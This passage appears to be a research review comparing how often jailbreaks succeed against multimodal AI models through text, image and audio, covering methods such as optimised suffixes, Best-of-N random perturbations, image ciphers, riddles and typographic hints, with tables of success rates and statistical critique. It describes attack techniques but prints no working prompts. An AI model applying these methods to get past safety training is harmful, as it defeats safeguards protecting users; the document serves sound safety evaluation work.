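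Text attacks seemed to transfer much better than image attacks. Zou and colleagues built suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model, and tried them on closed models from 2023. At least one of four suffixes worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% to GPT-4, but only 2.1% to Claude 2. The best single suffix built on both models worked on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suggest that similarity between models helped here too, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. They also found that long optimisation could reduce transfer, which suggests that suffixes, like images, can become too specific to the model they were built on.

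Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *FORCE* for why images transfer so badly between models. They found that a successful image stops working after tiny changes to its pixels or to the model's weights. The image relies on details of the early layers that other models don't share, and increasingly on fine pixel patterns with little visible meaning. Their method, also called FORCE, penalises both kinds of reliance during optimisation.

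Lin and colleagues also compared FORCE with GCG on five open models, using 100 requests. They built the FORCE images on LLaVA-1.5-7B and the GCG suffixes on Mistral-7B, then used both as transfer attacks. Neither attacker had access to the targets, so this was not a white-box comparison of text and images. The image attack got 100 tries per request, each with a different image. The paper also reports results for a single image, but doesn't give the number of tries for GCG.

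| Target model | GCG suffix | FORCE image, 100 tries | FORCE image, one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | 74% | 69% | 26% |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna | 53% | 92% | 55% |
| Idefics3 | 34% | 64% | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 13% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5% | 11% | 4% |

With 100 tries, images beat text on three models and lose on two. If GCG had a single try, the one-try column is the right comparison, and there text wins on three models and images on two. Several of these differences amount to only a few requests.

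The attackers had the same kind of access, but their proxies were not equally useful. With one try, text has its largest lead on LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, whose language model is a version of Mistral-7B, the model the suffixes came from. A text attack on that target is therefore close to a white-box attack. With 100 tries, images have their largest lead on InstructBLIP-Vicuna, which also shares a language model, Vicuna, with LLaVA-1.5. This match may matter less, because the findings of Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a shared language model helps images little.

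The choice of proxy matters. When Lin and colleagues built the images on InstructBLIP instead, the ASR on LLaVA-1.6-Mistral fell from 69% to 50%, a bigger change than the five-point gap between text and images on that model. A fairer test would use text and image attacks built on the same multimodal model. It would also use a better text optimiser, since Lin and colleagues compared an image attack tuned for transfer with a text method from 2023.

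FORCE rarely succeeded against closed models. With 100 tries on the same requests, its success rate was 2% on GPT-5, 2% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 10% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper reports a 100% improvement over ordinary PGD on GPT-5, which means two successes instead of one.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* and report strong transfer to black-box models. They restrict which patterns the optimiser can put in the image and aim for answers with the right meaning instead of exact wording. Both changes should keep the attack from fitting one model too closely. If the results hold up on other models, the failures of 2024 were also partly due to weak optimisers, in this case for images.

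JailBound's combined attack also transferred well, with an ASR of 75.2% on GPT-4o, 70.1% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 56.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Unattacked requests scored 31.9%, 18.8% and 20.5% under the same lenient judge, so the attack added between 36 and 51 points. But the attack uses an optimised suffix as well as an optimised image, and Song and colleagues' comparison doesn't include the suffix alone. An older attack in the comparison, which relies on an optimised image, scored 28.5% on GPT-4o, slightly less than unattacked requests. The suffix may well account for most of JailBound's gain.

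## What happens when every channel gets the same number of random tries?

Comparisons of optimised attacks depend on how good each optimiser is. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it doesn't optimise anything. It resends a request with random changes until one version works. It needs only black-box access and works in any channel. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), the main early test of one method across text, images and audio, used thousands of tries per request.

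### One method in three channels

The test used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard list for testing jailbreaks. For text, the researchers scrambled letters inside words, changed capitals at random and altered some characters. For images, they wrote the request in random fonts, sizes, colours and positions over a background of coloured blocks. For audio, people read the requests aloud, and the researchers varied the speed, pitch and volume and mixed in noise, music and other speech.

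GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers read every answer it flagged to keep false positives from building up over thousands of tries. They counted an answer as harmful if it gave relevant information, even if it was incomplete.

The table shows the ASR after 7,200 tries. The last column estimates how many text tries would have matched the image result.

| Model | Text | Image | Audio | Text tries that match the image ASR |
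|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 56% | 71% | 190 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 67% | not tested | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 33% | not tested | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 88% | not tested | 2,600 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% | 25% | 59% | 600 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61% | 46% | 71% | 1,600 |

Text attacks succeeded more often than image attacks on all six models, by between 4 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and 44 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Audio attacks succeeded more often than text attacks on the two Gemini models, by 10 or 11 points, but less often on GPT-4o.

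Audio leads on Gemini 1.5 Pro by about 18 requests. If the two runs had used separate random samples of 159 requests, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. Both runs used the same requests, so chance would probably produce such a gap less often than that.

All these models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the percentages above shouldn't be taken as estimates for current systems. Later researchers have rerun Best-of-N with text on newer models and with audio on open models.

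### How many tries is the gap worth?

On GPT-4o, text attacks reached a success rate of 49% after 100 tries, 59% after 250 and 74% after 1,000. Image attacks reached 54% after 6,000 tries and 56% after 7,200. By interpolation, text attacks would reach 56% after about 190 tries, so image attacks needed about 38 times as many. The ratio is more than 140 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and less than 3 on Claude 3 Opus.

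These ratios are probably too high because Hughes and colleagues stopped each search at its first success, then repeatedly shuffled the order of its tries to estimate results for smaller budgets. If a request first succeeded on try 400, shuffling puts that success in the first 100 tries a quarter of the time. But some searches end early by luck, and shuffling then inflates the estimated success rate at every smaller budget. For a request with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per try, the true chance of success within 100 tries is about 10%, but this method gives about 28% on average.

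The paper finds that the number of tries before the first success was spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. With that spread, shuffling makes the success rate after 100 tries look like the true rate after about 270. Correcting for this would cut the ratio on GPT-4o from 38 to about 14. However, when He and colleagues retested Best-of-N on GPT-4o with different requests, text attacks had a 54.5% success rate after 100 calls, so the published 49% may be close to correct. In either case, text needed far fewer tries than images to reach the same success rate.

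The ranking can also change if the attacker needs an input that works repeatedly. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful inputs again, they got harmful answers only about 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, successful images worked again 29% of the time and successful text only 15%, although text had originally succeeded on nearly twice as many requests as images.

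### The fitted curve

Hughes and colleagues found that one formula described the results well in all three channels:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

N is the number of tries, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant a sets how hard the model is to break with a single try, since −log(ASR) equals a when N is 1. The exponent b sets how quickly extra tries help. Each tenfold increase in N divides −log(ASR) by 10^b.

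For text on GPT-4o, the ASR was 49.4% after 100 tries and 74.4% after 1,000, so −log(ASR) fell from 0.706 to 0.296. Ten times as many tries divided −log(ASR) by 2.39, so b is about 0.38. Dividing by 2.39 again gives 0.124, or an ASR of 88.3% after 10,000 tries, compared with the measured 88.7%.

Forecasts based on the first 1,000 tries were off by an average of 4.4 points for text at 10,000 tries. At 7,200 tries, they were off by 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for audio.

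If two channels have the same b, the one that is easier to jailbreak always needs the same fraction of the other's tries to reach any given success rate, so the ranking never changes. The gap in percentage points still closes, because both curves approach 100%. If the exponents differ, the curves cross at some number of tries, and the channel with the larger b has the higher success rate from then on. Hughes and colleagues found similar exponents on many models, so crossings would be rare or happen only after very many tries.

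But small errors in the exponent b can greatly change long extrapolations. If image attacks on GPT-4o improve with the same exponent as text, 0.38, they would match text's 87% after about 320,000 tries. With an exponent of 0.30, they would need about 930,000.

### The dispute over the exponent

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that b isn't fixed. Biroli ran Best-of-N on five open text models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 requests and, in the longest runs, 10,000 variations of each. The paper tracks the share of requests not yet jailbroken, 1 − ASR, instead of −log(ASR). The exponent for that share rose from about 0.1 after two tries to more than 2 after several hundred.

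The exponent depends on how difficulty varies between requests. After N tries, the attack has broken most requests whose chance of success per try is well above 1/N. Further progress depends on how many requests have a chance just below that. The exponent stays constant only if the number of harder requests falls by the same factor each time the chance per try falls tenfold. The beta distribution that Feng and colleagues use has this property. Biroli finds that difficulty, measured as the negative logarithm of the chance per try, roughly follows a bell curve. In the tail of a bell curve, the number of requests falls by a larger factor with each tenfold drop, so the exponent keeps growing.

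The end of a measured curve can also mislead when a single difficult request accounts for nearly all the remaining failures, because the curve then reflects that request rather than the model in general.

Biroli fitted several curves to results from up to 100 variations and used them to predict the unbroken share at up to 10,000. The bell-curve model was off by a factor of at most about 1.2, while a power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model tested and the judge. The choice of judge weakens this result, since people confirmed only 14% of the answers the main judge flagged. But the bell-curve model was also the most accurate with a stricter judge, whose flags people confirmed 79% of the time.

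The two papers disagree less than it seems, because they measure different things. −log(ASR) and 1 − ASR are almost equal when the ASR is near 100%, but at an ASR of 25% they are 1.39 and 0.75. If an attack rarely works at first, 1 − ASR starts close to 1 and has to fall slowly, so its exponent starts near zero whatever happens later. The published text results for Gemini 1.5 Pro show the effect:

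| Range of tries | Exponent of −log(ASR) | Exponent of 1 − ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The fixed exponent therefore works well enough for a tenfold forecast on models where attack success is still far from 100%. Biroli's forecasts covered a hundredfold increase and reached almost complete success, where the choice of measure no longer matters much. Most of those tests added noise directly to the word vectors, which requires white-box access, but a check with altered characters fitted the same model.

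Biroli didn't test images or audio, so any conclusion about ranking channels is an inference. In the bell-curve model, a wider spread of difficulty helps an attacker who gets few tries and hurts one who gets many. An image attack might have a wider spread than a text attack if some of the pictures are easy to read and others are almost illegible. It could then be ahead of the text attack after ten tries and behind it after 10,000.

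A tenfold forecast is still good enough for a gap like the 31 points between text and images on GPT-4o. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the fixed curve predicts that text would reach audio's 59% after about 32,000 tries. That estimate is also fairly safe because it is only about three times as many tries as the longest text run. The estimate of 320,000 image tries on GPT-4o is much less reliable.

### Were the tries equivalent?

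Every channel got the same number of tries, but the tries changed different things. The text attack scrambled letters, which changes the tokens that the language model receives. The image attack kept the spelling and changed only how the writing looked. If an image encoder produces similar vectors for the same sentence in different fonts, thousands of pictures may do little more than repeat the request. Writing the scrambled text inside the pictures would have been a fairer test.

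The visual changes had some effect, since 500 tries with plain white writing on black produced no harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the ASR after 500 tries with random changes was 3.5 times that of plain repetition for text and 4.75 times for audio. The changes to audio may therefore have been more effective, which would help explain audio's lead.

The researchers also gave audio more attention. They came up with Best-of-N while attacking audio models, and they tested several strengths and combinations of sound effects before settling on one. They say they did little overall to optimise their choice of changes. More work on the text or image changes might have raised the scores for those inputs.

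The GPT-4o results have their own problems. The audio test used OpenAI's Realtime API, an interface for live spoken conversation, so the model behind it may have differed from the one that received text and images. According to a footnote in the paper's audio appendix, the GPT-4o audio results cover only 74 of the 159 requests. If the 71% figure comes from that subset, its margin of error is about 10 points either way. The researchers also sent images to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at low fidelity, which may have made small writing harder to read, but that can't explain why image attacks did worse than text attacks on the Claude and Gemini models.

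Audio answers had a limit of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. An answer had to be longer than 50 words to count, and partial information was enough, so most of the harmful answers would still have qualified. If anything, the limit probably prevented a few audio successes, which makes audio's lead over text on Gemini more convincing.

A search stopped as soon as the automatic judge flagged an answer. If manual review then rejected that answer, the request counted as a failure, even though the attacker had tries left. Hughes and colleagues say this is why progress levelled off on Claude 3 Opus. They also filtered out false positives using phrases specific to each channel, so the number of searches that ended too early may well differ between channels. The small gap on Opus is therefore the least reliable of the six.

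### The same words, typed and spoken

The paper's appendix contains a better matched comparison of text and audio. The researchers used an attacker model to write 164 opening passages, each meant to make the target drop its safeguards when placed before a harmful request. They tried each passage both typed and spoken.

On Gemini 1.5 Flash, 161 of the 164 passages worked better in speech. The average ASR was 33.8% spoken and 5.4% typed. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 129 worked better in speech, with averages of 5.8% and 1.4%. They also ran a version of Best-of-N in which each try used a passage picked at random, with no sound effects or scrambling:

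| | Flash, typed | Flash, spoken | Pro, typed | Pro, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tries to reach 50% | 63 | 3 | not reached | 31 |
| Highest ASR | 57.9% | 98.1% | 42.1% | 74.2% |

Because the text and audio attacks used the same words, this result doesn't depend on whether changing the pitch is as powerful as scrambling a word. The attacker model developed some passages against Flash in text and others in audio. The paper reports that both kinds generally worked better in audio, which suggests the difference didn't come only from passages tailored to speech. This is good evidence that audio was the more vulnerable channel on Gemini 1.5, though it doesn't extend to other developers' models.

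Opening passages could also reverse the position of images. Hughes and colleagues combined them with the usual random changes and allowed 6,000 tries on Gemini 1.5 Flash:

| Channel | Random changes only | With an opening passage |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 57.9% | 93.7% |
| Image | 45.3% | 100% |
| Audio | 70.4% | 94.3% |

Images went from last place to first, and needed only three tries to match their earlier score. But the researchers searched for a suitable passage separately in each channel, and the 6,000 tries don't include that search. They also fixed the size, thickness and position of the writing in the images to make the longer text fit, which may have made it easier to read. The plain image attack may have done badly on Flash because it was crude or hard to read, not because Flash had strong safeguards against image attacks.

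The reversal didn't happen on GPT-4o, where text with an opening passage still beat images, 96.9% to 81.8%. Giving every channel the same number of random tries removes one source of unfairness, but the outcome still depends on what the attacker varies.

### Keeping the content fixed

Another approach is to send identical content through each channel. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) asked models questions about videos and added a statement in favour of a particular wrong answer. They presented it as text in the prompt, speech over the soundtrack or writing on the screen. The attack succeeded if the model chose that answer.

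These results come from WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos. The last column shows how often the model chose the attacker's answer with no hint, which is fairly common because the questions have so few options.

| Model | Typed | Spoken | On screen | No hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.9% | 60.6% | 73.2% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.6% | 48.3% | 49.8% | 14.6% |
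| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53.8% | 43.4% | 56.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.6% | 32.2% | 41.0% | 10.0% |

Typed hints worked best on Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on-screen hints worked best on the other two models. Spoken hints never worked best, but they beat typed hints on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The ranking also depended on the questions, since on a second benchmark, where models identify objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed on-screen hints more often than typed ones, though all its rates there were below 3%.

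Even when the content is fixed, it is hard to match the strength of delivery across channels. Chen and Ghadiyaram doubled the volume of the speech and repeated it throughout the clip. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the spoken attack succeeded 21.9% of the time at very low volume and 54.7% at the usual volume. Wording mattered even more. A spoken hint that gave only the letter of the wrong answer succeeded 23% of the time, while one that a language model wrote to be persuasive succeeded 82%. That 59-point difference is far larger than the 16-point gap between the best and worst channels on the same model.

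The results also depend on how well the model understands the input. PandaGPT, an older model, hardly ever followed the spoken hints, which Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute to its poor speech recognition.

The study shows that models differ in how much weight they give to typed, spoken and written words. It doesn't measure jailbreaks, because the models gave wrong answers rather than harmful ones. A model has no reason to refuse a harmless multiple-choice question, so the study can't show whether safety training works equally well in every channel.

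Ford and colleagues found differences of this kind with harmful requests. The odds of breaking GPT-5 were 9% of those for Pixtral Large when the attack was text only, and 16% when it included an image. Images therefore helped attackers more on GPT-5 than on Pixtral Large, or hurt them less. But the model mattered far more than the channel. The odds of breaking Pixtral Large were at least ten times those of breaking Claude Sonnet 4.5, with or without images.

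### What developers report

Developers are well placed to compare channels on current models because they have full access and can make as many calls as they like, but their published results don't always allow the comparison.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers two voice models released in July 2026. In one test, OpenAI wrote difficult prompts based on its safety policies, converted them to speech and measured how often the models' responses were safe. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 on illicit behaviour, compared with 0.63 for the model behind the older Advanced Voice Mode. Across all eight categories, GPT-Live-1's scores ranged from 0.84 for mental health to 1.00 for hate.

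OpenAI focused the test on areas where it expected its existing models to do badly, so the older model's scores don't represent normal use. The new models can pass difficult work to other OpenAI models, and their scores include the results of that work. Every prompt in this test began as text, so OpenAI could have run the typed versions too and produced matched pairs, but the card reports only the spoken ones. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for GPT-Live-1's successor, GPT-Live-1.1.

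OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with forbidden requests that combine text and pictures. Astra generally gave safe responses more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, except for a drop in the hate category that wasn't statistically significant. Because every request used both channels, the scores don't measure how much the pictures alone contributed.

The same card includes a jailbreak test that is closer to what we need to compare channels. Automated attackers hold conversations with the model and adapt to its answers, and OpenAI plots how often the model withstands all n attempts as n increases. That rate is one minus the attack success rate (ASR) for a budget of n attempts. Separate curves for text, image and audio attacks would show whether the rankings from 2024 still hold.

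## Are images still the weak point when the same trick is also tried in text?

On many models, images are not the weak point when the same trick is also tried in text. Most image jailbreaks combine a picture with a trick, such as writing the request in code, and the trick may work just as well in text. When researchers tried the same trick in both, image attacks succeeded more often on some models and text attacks on others. The largest advantages for images come from studies that used a trick in the image but left the text request unchanged.

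### Four tricks in two channels

Azulay and colleagues ran the most useful test of this kind, on six models released in late 2025 and early 2026. They took 159 requests from HarmBench and tried four ways of hiding the harmful part in pictures:

- **Cipher:** symbols stand for the words of the request, and a second picture gives the key.
- **Object replacement:** an everyday object appears in a scene where a harmful one would normally be.
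- **Word replacement:** a placeholder appears on something like a book cover or sign, where the surroundings suggest the original word.
- **Riddle:** the answer to a visual analogy is the missing word.

The cipher encodes the whole request. The other three attacks replace up to four revealing words or phrases in the typed request with gaps, which the model has to fill from the pictures.

Each trick also has a text version. The text cipher uses invented words and a typed key, and the text riddles describe the analogies in words. The two replacement attacks share one text counterpart, which puts a harmless word into sentences where a harmful one belongs.

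The table shows the ASR for each pair, with the image version first. The cipher and replacement attacks had five tries per request.

| Image / text (%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 40.9 / 10.7 | 8.2 / 5.7 | 97.5 / 89.3 | 14.5 / 15.1 | 86.2 / 86.8 | 87.4 / 84.9 |
| Object replacement | 4.1 / 8.1 | 11.5 / 16.9 | 52.0 / 58.8 | 45.6 / 19.0 | 35.6 / 29.5 | 41.1 / 39.0 |
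| Word replacement | 12.9 / 8.1 | 14.4 / 16.9 | 32.8 / 58.8 | 48.6 / 19.0 | 51.5 / 29.5 | 58.1 / 39.0 |
| Riddle | 13.8 / 39.6 | 13.2 / 24.5 | 52.2 / 67.9 | 6.3 / – | 29.6 / 51.6 | 38.4 / 62.3 |

The paper gives no text riddle result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which leaves 23 pairs of image and text results. Images lead in 11 and text in 12. The abstract cites the cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5, where images have their largest lead in the table. Text riddles beat image riddles by 11 to 26 points on all five models that have both results.

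With a single try, images led in 10 pairs and text in 13. Going from one try to five added at most 4 points to the text replacement attack, but 5 to 21 points to word replacement in images. The image attack may have gained more because models read the same picture differently from one try to the next.

Two of the three judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also targets, so they graded some of their own answers. That could distort comparisons between models but is less likely to favour one channel over another.

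### Which gaps could be chance?

The cipher percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 159 requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 65 requests as images and 17 as text. GPT-5.2 complied with 13 as images and 9 as text, a difference of four requests.

A simple check treats the two versions as separate samples of n requests, with success rates p₁ and p₂. The standard error of the gap is then:

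SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For GPT-5.2, the standard error of the gap is 2.8 points, so the 95% range runs from 3 points in favour of text to 8 in favour of images. For Haiku, the standard error is 4.6 points, and the range runs from 21 to 39 points in favour of images.

This check doesn't account for both versions using the same requests. Some requests are much easier to get answered than others, and a paired test removes that variation by using only the requests where the versions gave different results. Suppose b requests worked only as images and c only as text. If the versions were equally strong, each of those b + c requests would be equally likely to have worked as an image or as text.

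The simple check, which compares only the totals, can disagree with the paired test, which compares results request by request. Suppose an image attack succeeds on 40 of 159 requests and its text version on 28. The simple check can't rule out chance. But if all 28 text successes were also image successes, then 12 requests worked only as images (b = 12) and none worked only as text (c = 0). Chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 2,000 tests. If only eight requests worked in both channels, b is 32 and c is 20, and chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in eight.

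Azulay and colleagues publish only totals, so b and c are unknown, but the totals limit what they can be. On GPT-5.2, the evidence that images work better is strongest if all nine text successes also worked as images. Then b is 4 and c is 0, and chance would still produce a gap that large one time in eight. On Haiku, the evidence is weakest if no request worked in both channels. Then b is 65 and c is 17, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tests.

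On Haiku, images added 22 successes over text on cybercrime and 12 on other illegal activities, but none on misinformation, where both versions worked on 9 of 27 requests. On GPT-5.2, 11 of the 13 image successes were misinformation requests.

### How alike are the two versions?

The cipher's text and image versions are the most closely matched. Both split up the request in the same way, pad the key with unused words and give the model the same kind of instructions. Both keys also contain the real words, typed in the text version and drawn in the image version. The result is therefore good evidence that Claude Haiku 4.5 was less strict about harmful words when they appeared in an image.

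The image trick may have worked better because it was new, rather than because it used a picture. Researchers had published text ciphers by 2024, so developers had more time to train their models against those than against the image trick. A new text trick might have worked just as well.

The replacement pairs match less well. The object attack uses three generated pictures for each missing word, and a picture of a scene can give more or different clues than a few sentences. The instructions sent with the two kinds of picture also differ. Judging from the percentages, the text version covered 146 to 148 requests, while word replacement in images covered only 134 to 139 on the five models with detailed results. The paper also defines success inconsistently. Its main text counts only full compliance, but an appendix on word replacement also counts partial compliance. If the published scores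 for that attack use the looser rule, they overstate the lead for images.

The riddle pairs probably favour text. A language model first wrote each riddle in words, then an image generator drew it, so any clue the generator drew badly was lost only from the image version.

Azulay and colleagues also measured a pattern of activity linked to refusal in Qwen3-VL-32B. In the later layers, it was strongest for openly harmful text, weaker for openly harmful pictures, and much weaker for the replacement attacks in both text and images. This is consistent with a real gap between text and images for openly harmful requests, but it also suggests that the replacement trick can suppress refusal without a picture.

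### When the model misses the point

The paper reports the share of all answers that received each grade, which doesn't depend on the number of tries. Some attacks failed because the model misunderstood the input, so the last column below leaves out those answers. Rows don't add up to 100% because some answers complied only partly.

| | Refused | Misunderstood | Complied | Complied, leaving out misunderstood |
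|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, cipher in image | 45.8% | 37.2% | 13.5% | 21% |
| Haiku, cipher in text | 95.2% | 0.6% | 3.9% | 4% |
| Haiku, riddle in image | 25.8% | 67.8% | 5.4% | 17% |
| Haiku, riddle in text | 37.9% | 37.1% | 22.2% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, riddle in image | 12.4% | 70.4% | 16.7% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, riddle in text | 27.1% | 38.1% | 33.8% | 55% |

Misunderstanding explains all of the lead that text riddles have over image riddles on Qwen3-VL-235B, but only part of it on Haiku, where text still leads 35% to 17% after excluding answers in which the model misunderstood the riddle. For the cipher on Haiku, excluding misunderstandings makes the image version look even stronger compared with text. The last column is only a rough guide, because the riddles a model solves as images may hide milder requests than the ones it solves as text.

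Azulay and colleagues conclude that image attacks may become more potent as models get better at visual reasoning. This is plausible for the riddles, which models misread most of the time. But a better model may also have better safety training. The image cipher succeeded on 97.5% of requests to Gemini 3 Flash but only 14.5% of requests to the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The success rate of word replacement rose from 32.8% to 48.6% between the same two models, so image attacks don't all get stronger or all get weaker as models advance.

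### The best attack in each channel

An attacker doesn't have to use the same trick in both channels. The paper also tested five older image attacks on the same models, including FigStep, which shows the request as written words. The best attack in each channel was:

| Model | Best text attack | Best text attack without riddles | Best image attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Riddle, 24.5% | Replacement, 16.9% | Word replacement, 14.4% |
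| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Riddle, 39.6% | Cipher, 10.7% | FigStep, 45.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Cipher, 89.3% | Cipher, 89.3% | Cipher, 97.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Replacement, 19.0% | Replacement, 19.0% | Word replacement, 48.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Cipher, 86.8% | Cipher, 86.8% | Cipher, 86.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Cipher, 84.9% | Cipher, 84.9% | Cipher, 87.4% |

Images lead by 30 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 6 on Haiku, while text leads by 10 on GPT-5.2. There is almost no difference on the two Qwen models.

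The riddles could get more tries than the other new attacks, which got five each. The researchers created up to three riddles for each missing word, tested every combination, and counted a success if any combination worked. A request with two missing words could therefore get nine tries, and one with four could get 81. Without the riddles, the lead for text on GPT-5.2 shrinks to 2.5 points, which could easily be due to chance, and the lead for images on Haiku grows to 35 points.

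Leaving out the riddles would be unfair to text, because they also did well per answer. Haiku complied in 22.2% of its answers to text riddles, compared with 33.0% for a single try of FigStep. Images therefore probably have the stronger attack on Haiku, by more than the 6 points in the table but less than 35.

The missing text riddle result probably wouldn't change the ranking on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The image riddle succeeded on 6.3% of requests to that model, so the text version would have to beat it by 42 percentage points to match the best image attack. The largest gap between text and image riddles on any other model was 26 points.

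The choice of attacks favours images more generally. Each image score is the best of nine attacks and each text score is the best of three, all of them versions of the paper's own tricks. The comparison doesn't include established text jailbreaks such as TAP or Best-of-N. The paper can therefore show that an image attack beats the text version of the same idea, but not that image attacks beat the strongest text attacks.

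### Plain requests in seven languages

A simpler way to match the channels is to put the same words in a picture and add nothing else. Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, did this with three sets of 140 requests in seven languages. They sent each request both as typed text and as a picture of black writing on a white background. They also repeated both versions with an old, widely known jailbreak placed before the conversation. The jailbreak was always typed, so only the request changed channel.

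These are the average success rates in English and in Slovenian, one of the languages where images did best:

| | Text | Text with jailbreak | Image | Image with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, English | 1% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Slovenian | 2% | 1% | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Scout, English | 11% | 21% | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Slovenian | 5% | 10% | 22% | 29% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, English | 2% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
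| Qwen2-VL-72B, Slovenian | 9% | 14% | 29% | 26% |

In English, images and text are about even. The best image version leads on GPT-4.1-mini, the best text version leads on Llama 4 Scout, and they tie on Qwen2-VL. In Slovenian, images lead clearly on all three models. Across all 21 combinations of model and language, the best image version leads in 17, the best text version leads in three, and they tie in one.

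Machine translation may have made some requests clumsy, but the typed and image versions used the same translations, so clumsy wording alone can't explain the gap. GPT-4.1-mini also refused less often when plain requests in Slovenian were in pictures (54%) than when they were typed (79%). Derner and Batistič suggest that safety training covers these languages less well, and the weakness appears to be worse when the words are in an image.

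The test provides less evidence about strong attacks. GPT-4.1-mini refused typed requests more often with the jailbreak than without it in all seven languages, so the jailbreak was a poor measure of what a text attacker could do to that model. The jailbreak did work on Llama 4 Scout, where it made text attacks more successful than image attacks in three languages.

### Pairs written by experienced testers

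Ford and colleagues, who found no credible overall difference between channels across 363 pairs, also tested a translation into Mexican Spanish. The pattern from *Beyond Words* hardly appears there. In Spanish, text attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time and attacks with an image 22.6%. The English rates were 28.8% and 26.7%.

The reason may be that most of these image versions still included the harmful words as typed text. Only 89 of the 363 put the words inside the picture. Another 63 paired a harmful picture with an innocent caption, and these did better in Spanish. Role play and other verbal strategies became less effective in Spanish, and Ford and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that visual and verbal attacks succeed through separate mechanisms. But different people rated the two languages, and the overall success rate of attacks with an image fell in Spanish on three of the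 four models. The result is better evidence that images held up relative to verbal tricks than that they became more dangerous.

The results by model are more informative than the average. An earlier study by two of the same researchers had used the same English scenarios on the previous generation of models, which allows a comparison over time:

| Developer | Older model, text / image | Newer model, text / image |
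|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 14.3% / 7.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 11.6% / 10.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 30.1% / 8.4% | GPT-5, 17.7% / 18.6% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B, 63.6% / 61.2% | Pixtral Large, 55.4% / 45.5% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus, 31.9% / 45.4% | Qwen Omni, 30.5% / 31.9% |

On GPT-4o, text attacks succeeded more often than image attacks, by 22 points. That lead disappeared on GPT-5, where text attacks were less successful and the success rate of attacks with an image more than doubled. On Alibaba's models, a 13-point lead for images shrank to about 1 point from one generation to the next. A ranking measured on one generation is therefore a poor predictor of the ranking on the next, even for the same developer and the same attacks. The size of these changes is less certain, because the raters may have been stricter in one study than in the other.

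Pixtral Large is the only newer model with a clear difference between channels in English, and text is its weaker channel. In the statistical analysis, image attacks also drew slightly more harmful answers from GPT-5, and text attacks drew slightly more harmful ones from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those smaller effects are doubtful because the analysis treats nine people's ratings of one answer almost like nine separate tests. It has no term for differences between individual answers to the same scenario, so small differences look more certain than they are.

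### When only the image gets the trick

*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger gap. According to the abstract, models with almost perfect safety on text (0% ASR) fail more than 75% of the time when the input is an altered image or recording. The image attacks were FigStep, a variant of FigStep that breaks up telltale words, and a method that moves the telltale phrase into a picture.

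Kumar and colleagues used the original prompts as the text baseline and made no equivalent changes to them, although breaking up a word, moving a phrase and rewriting the request as a list can all be done in typed text. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the image and the trick. The gap between an unchanged request and a disguised one would probably be large with any type of input.

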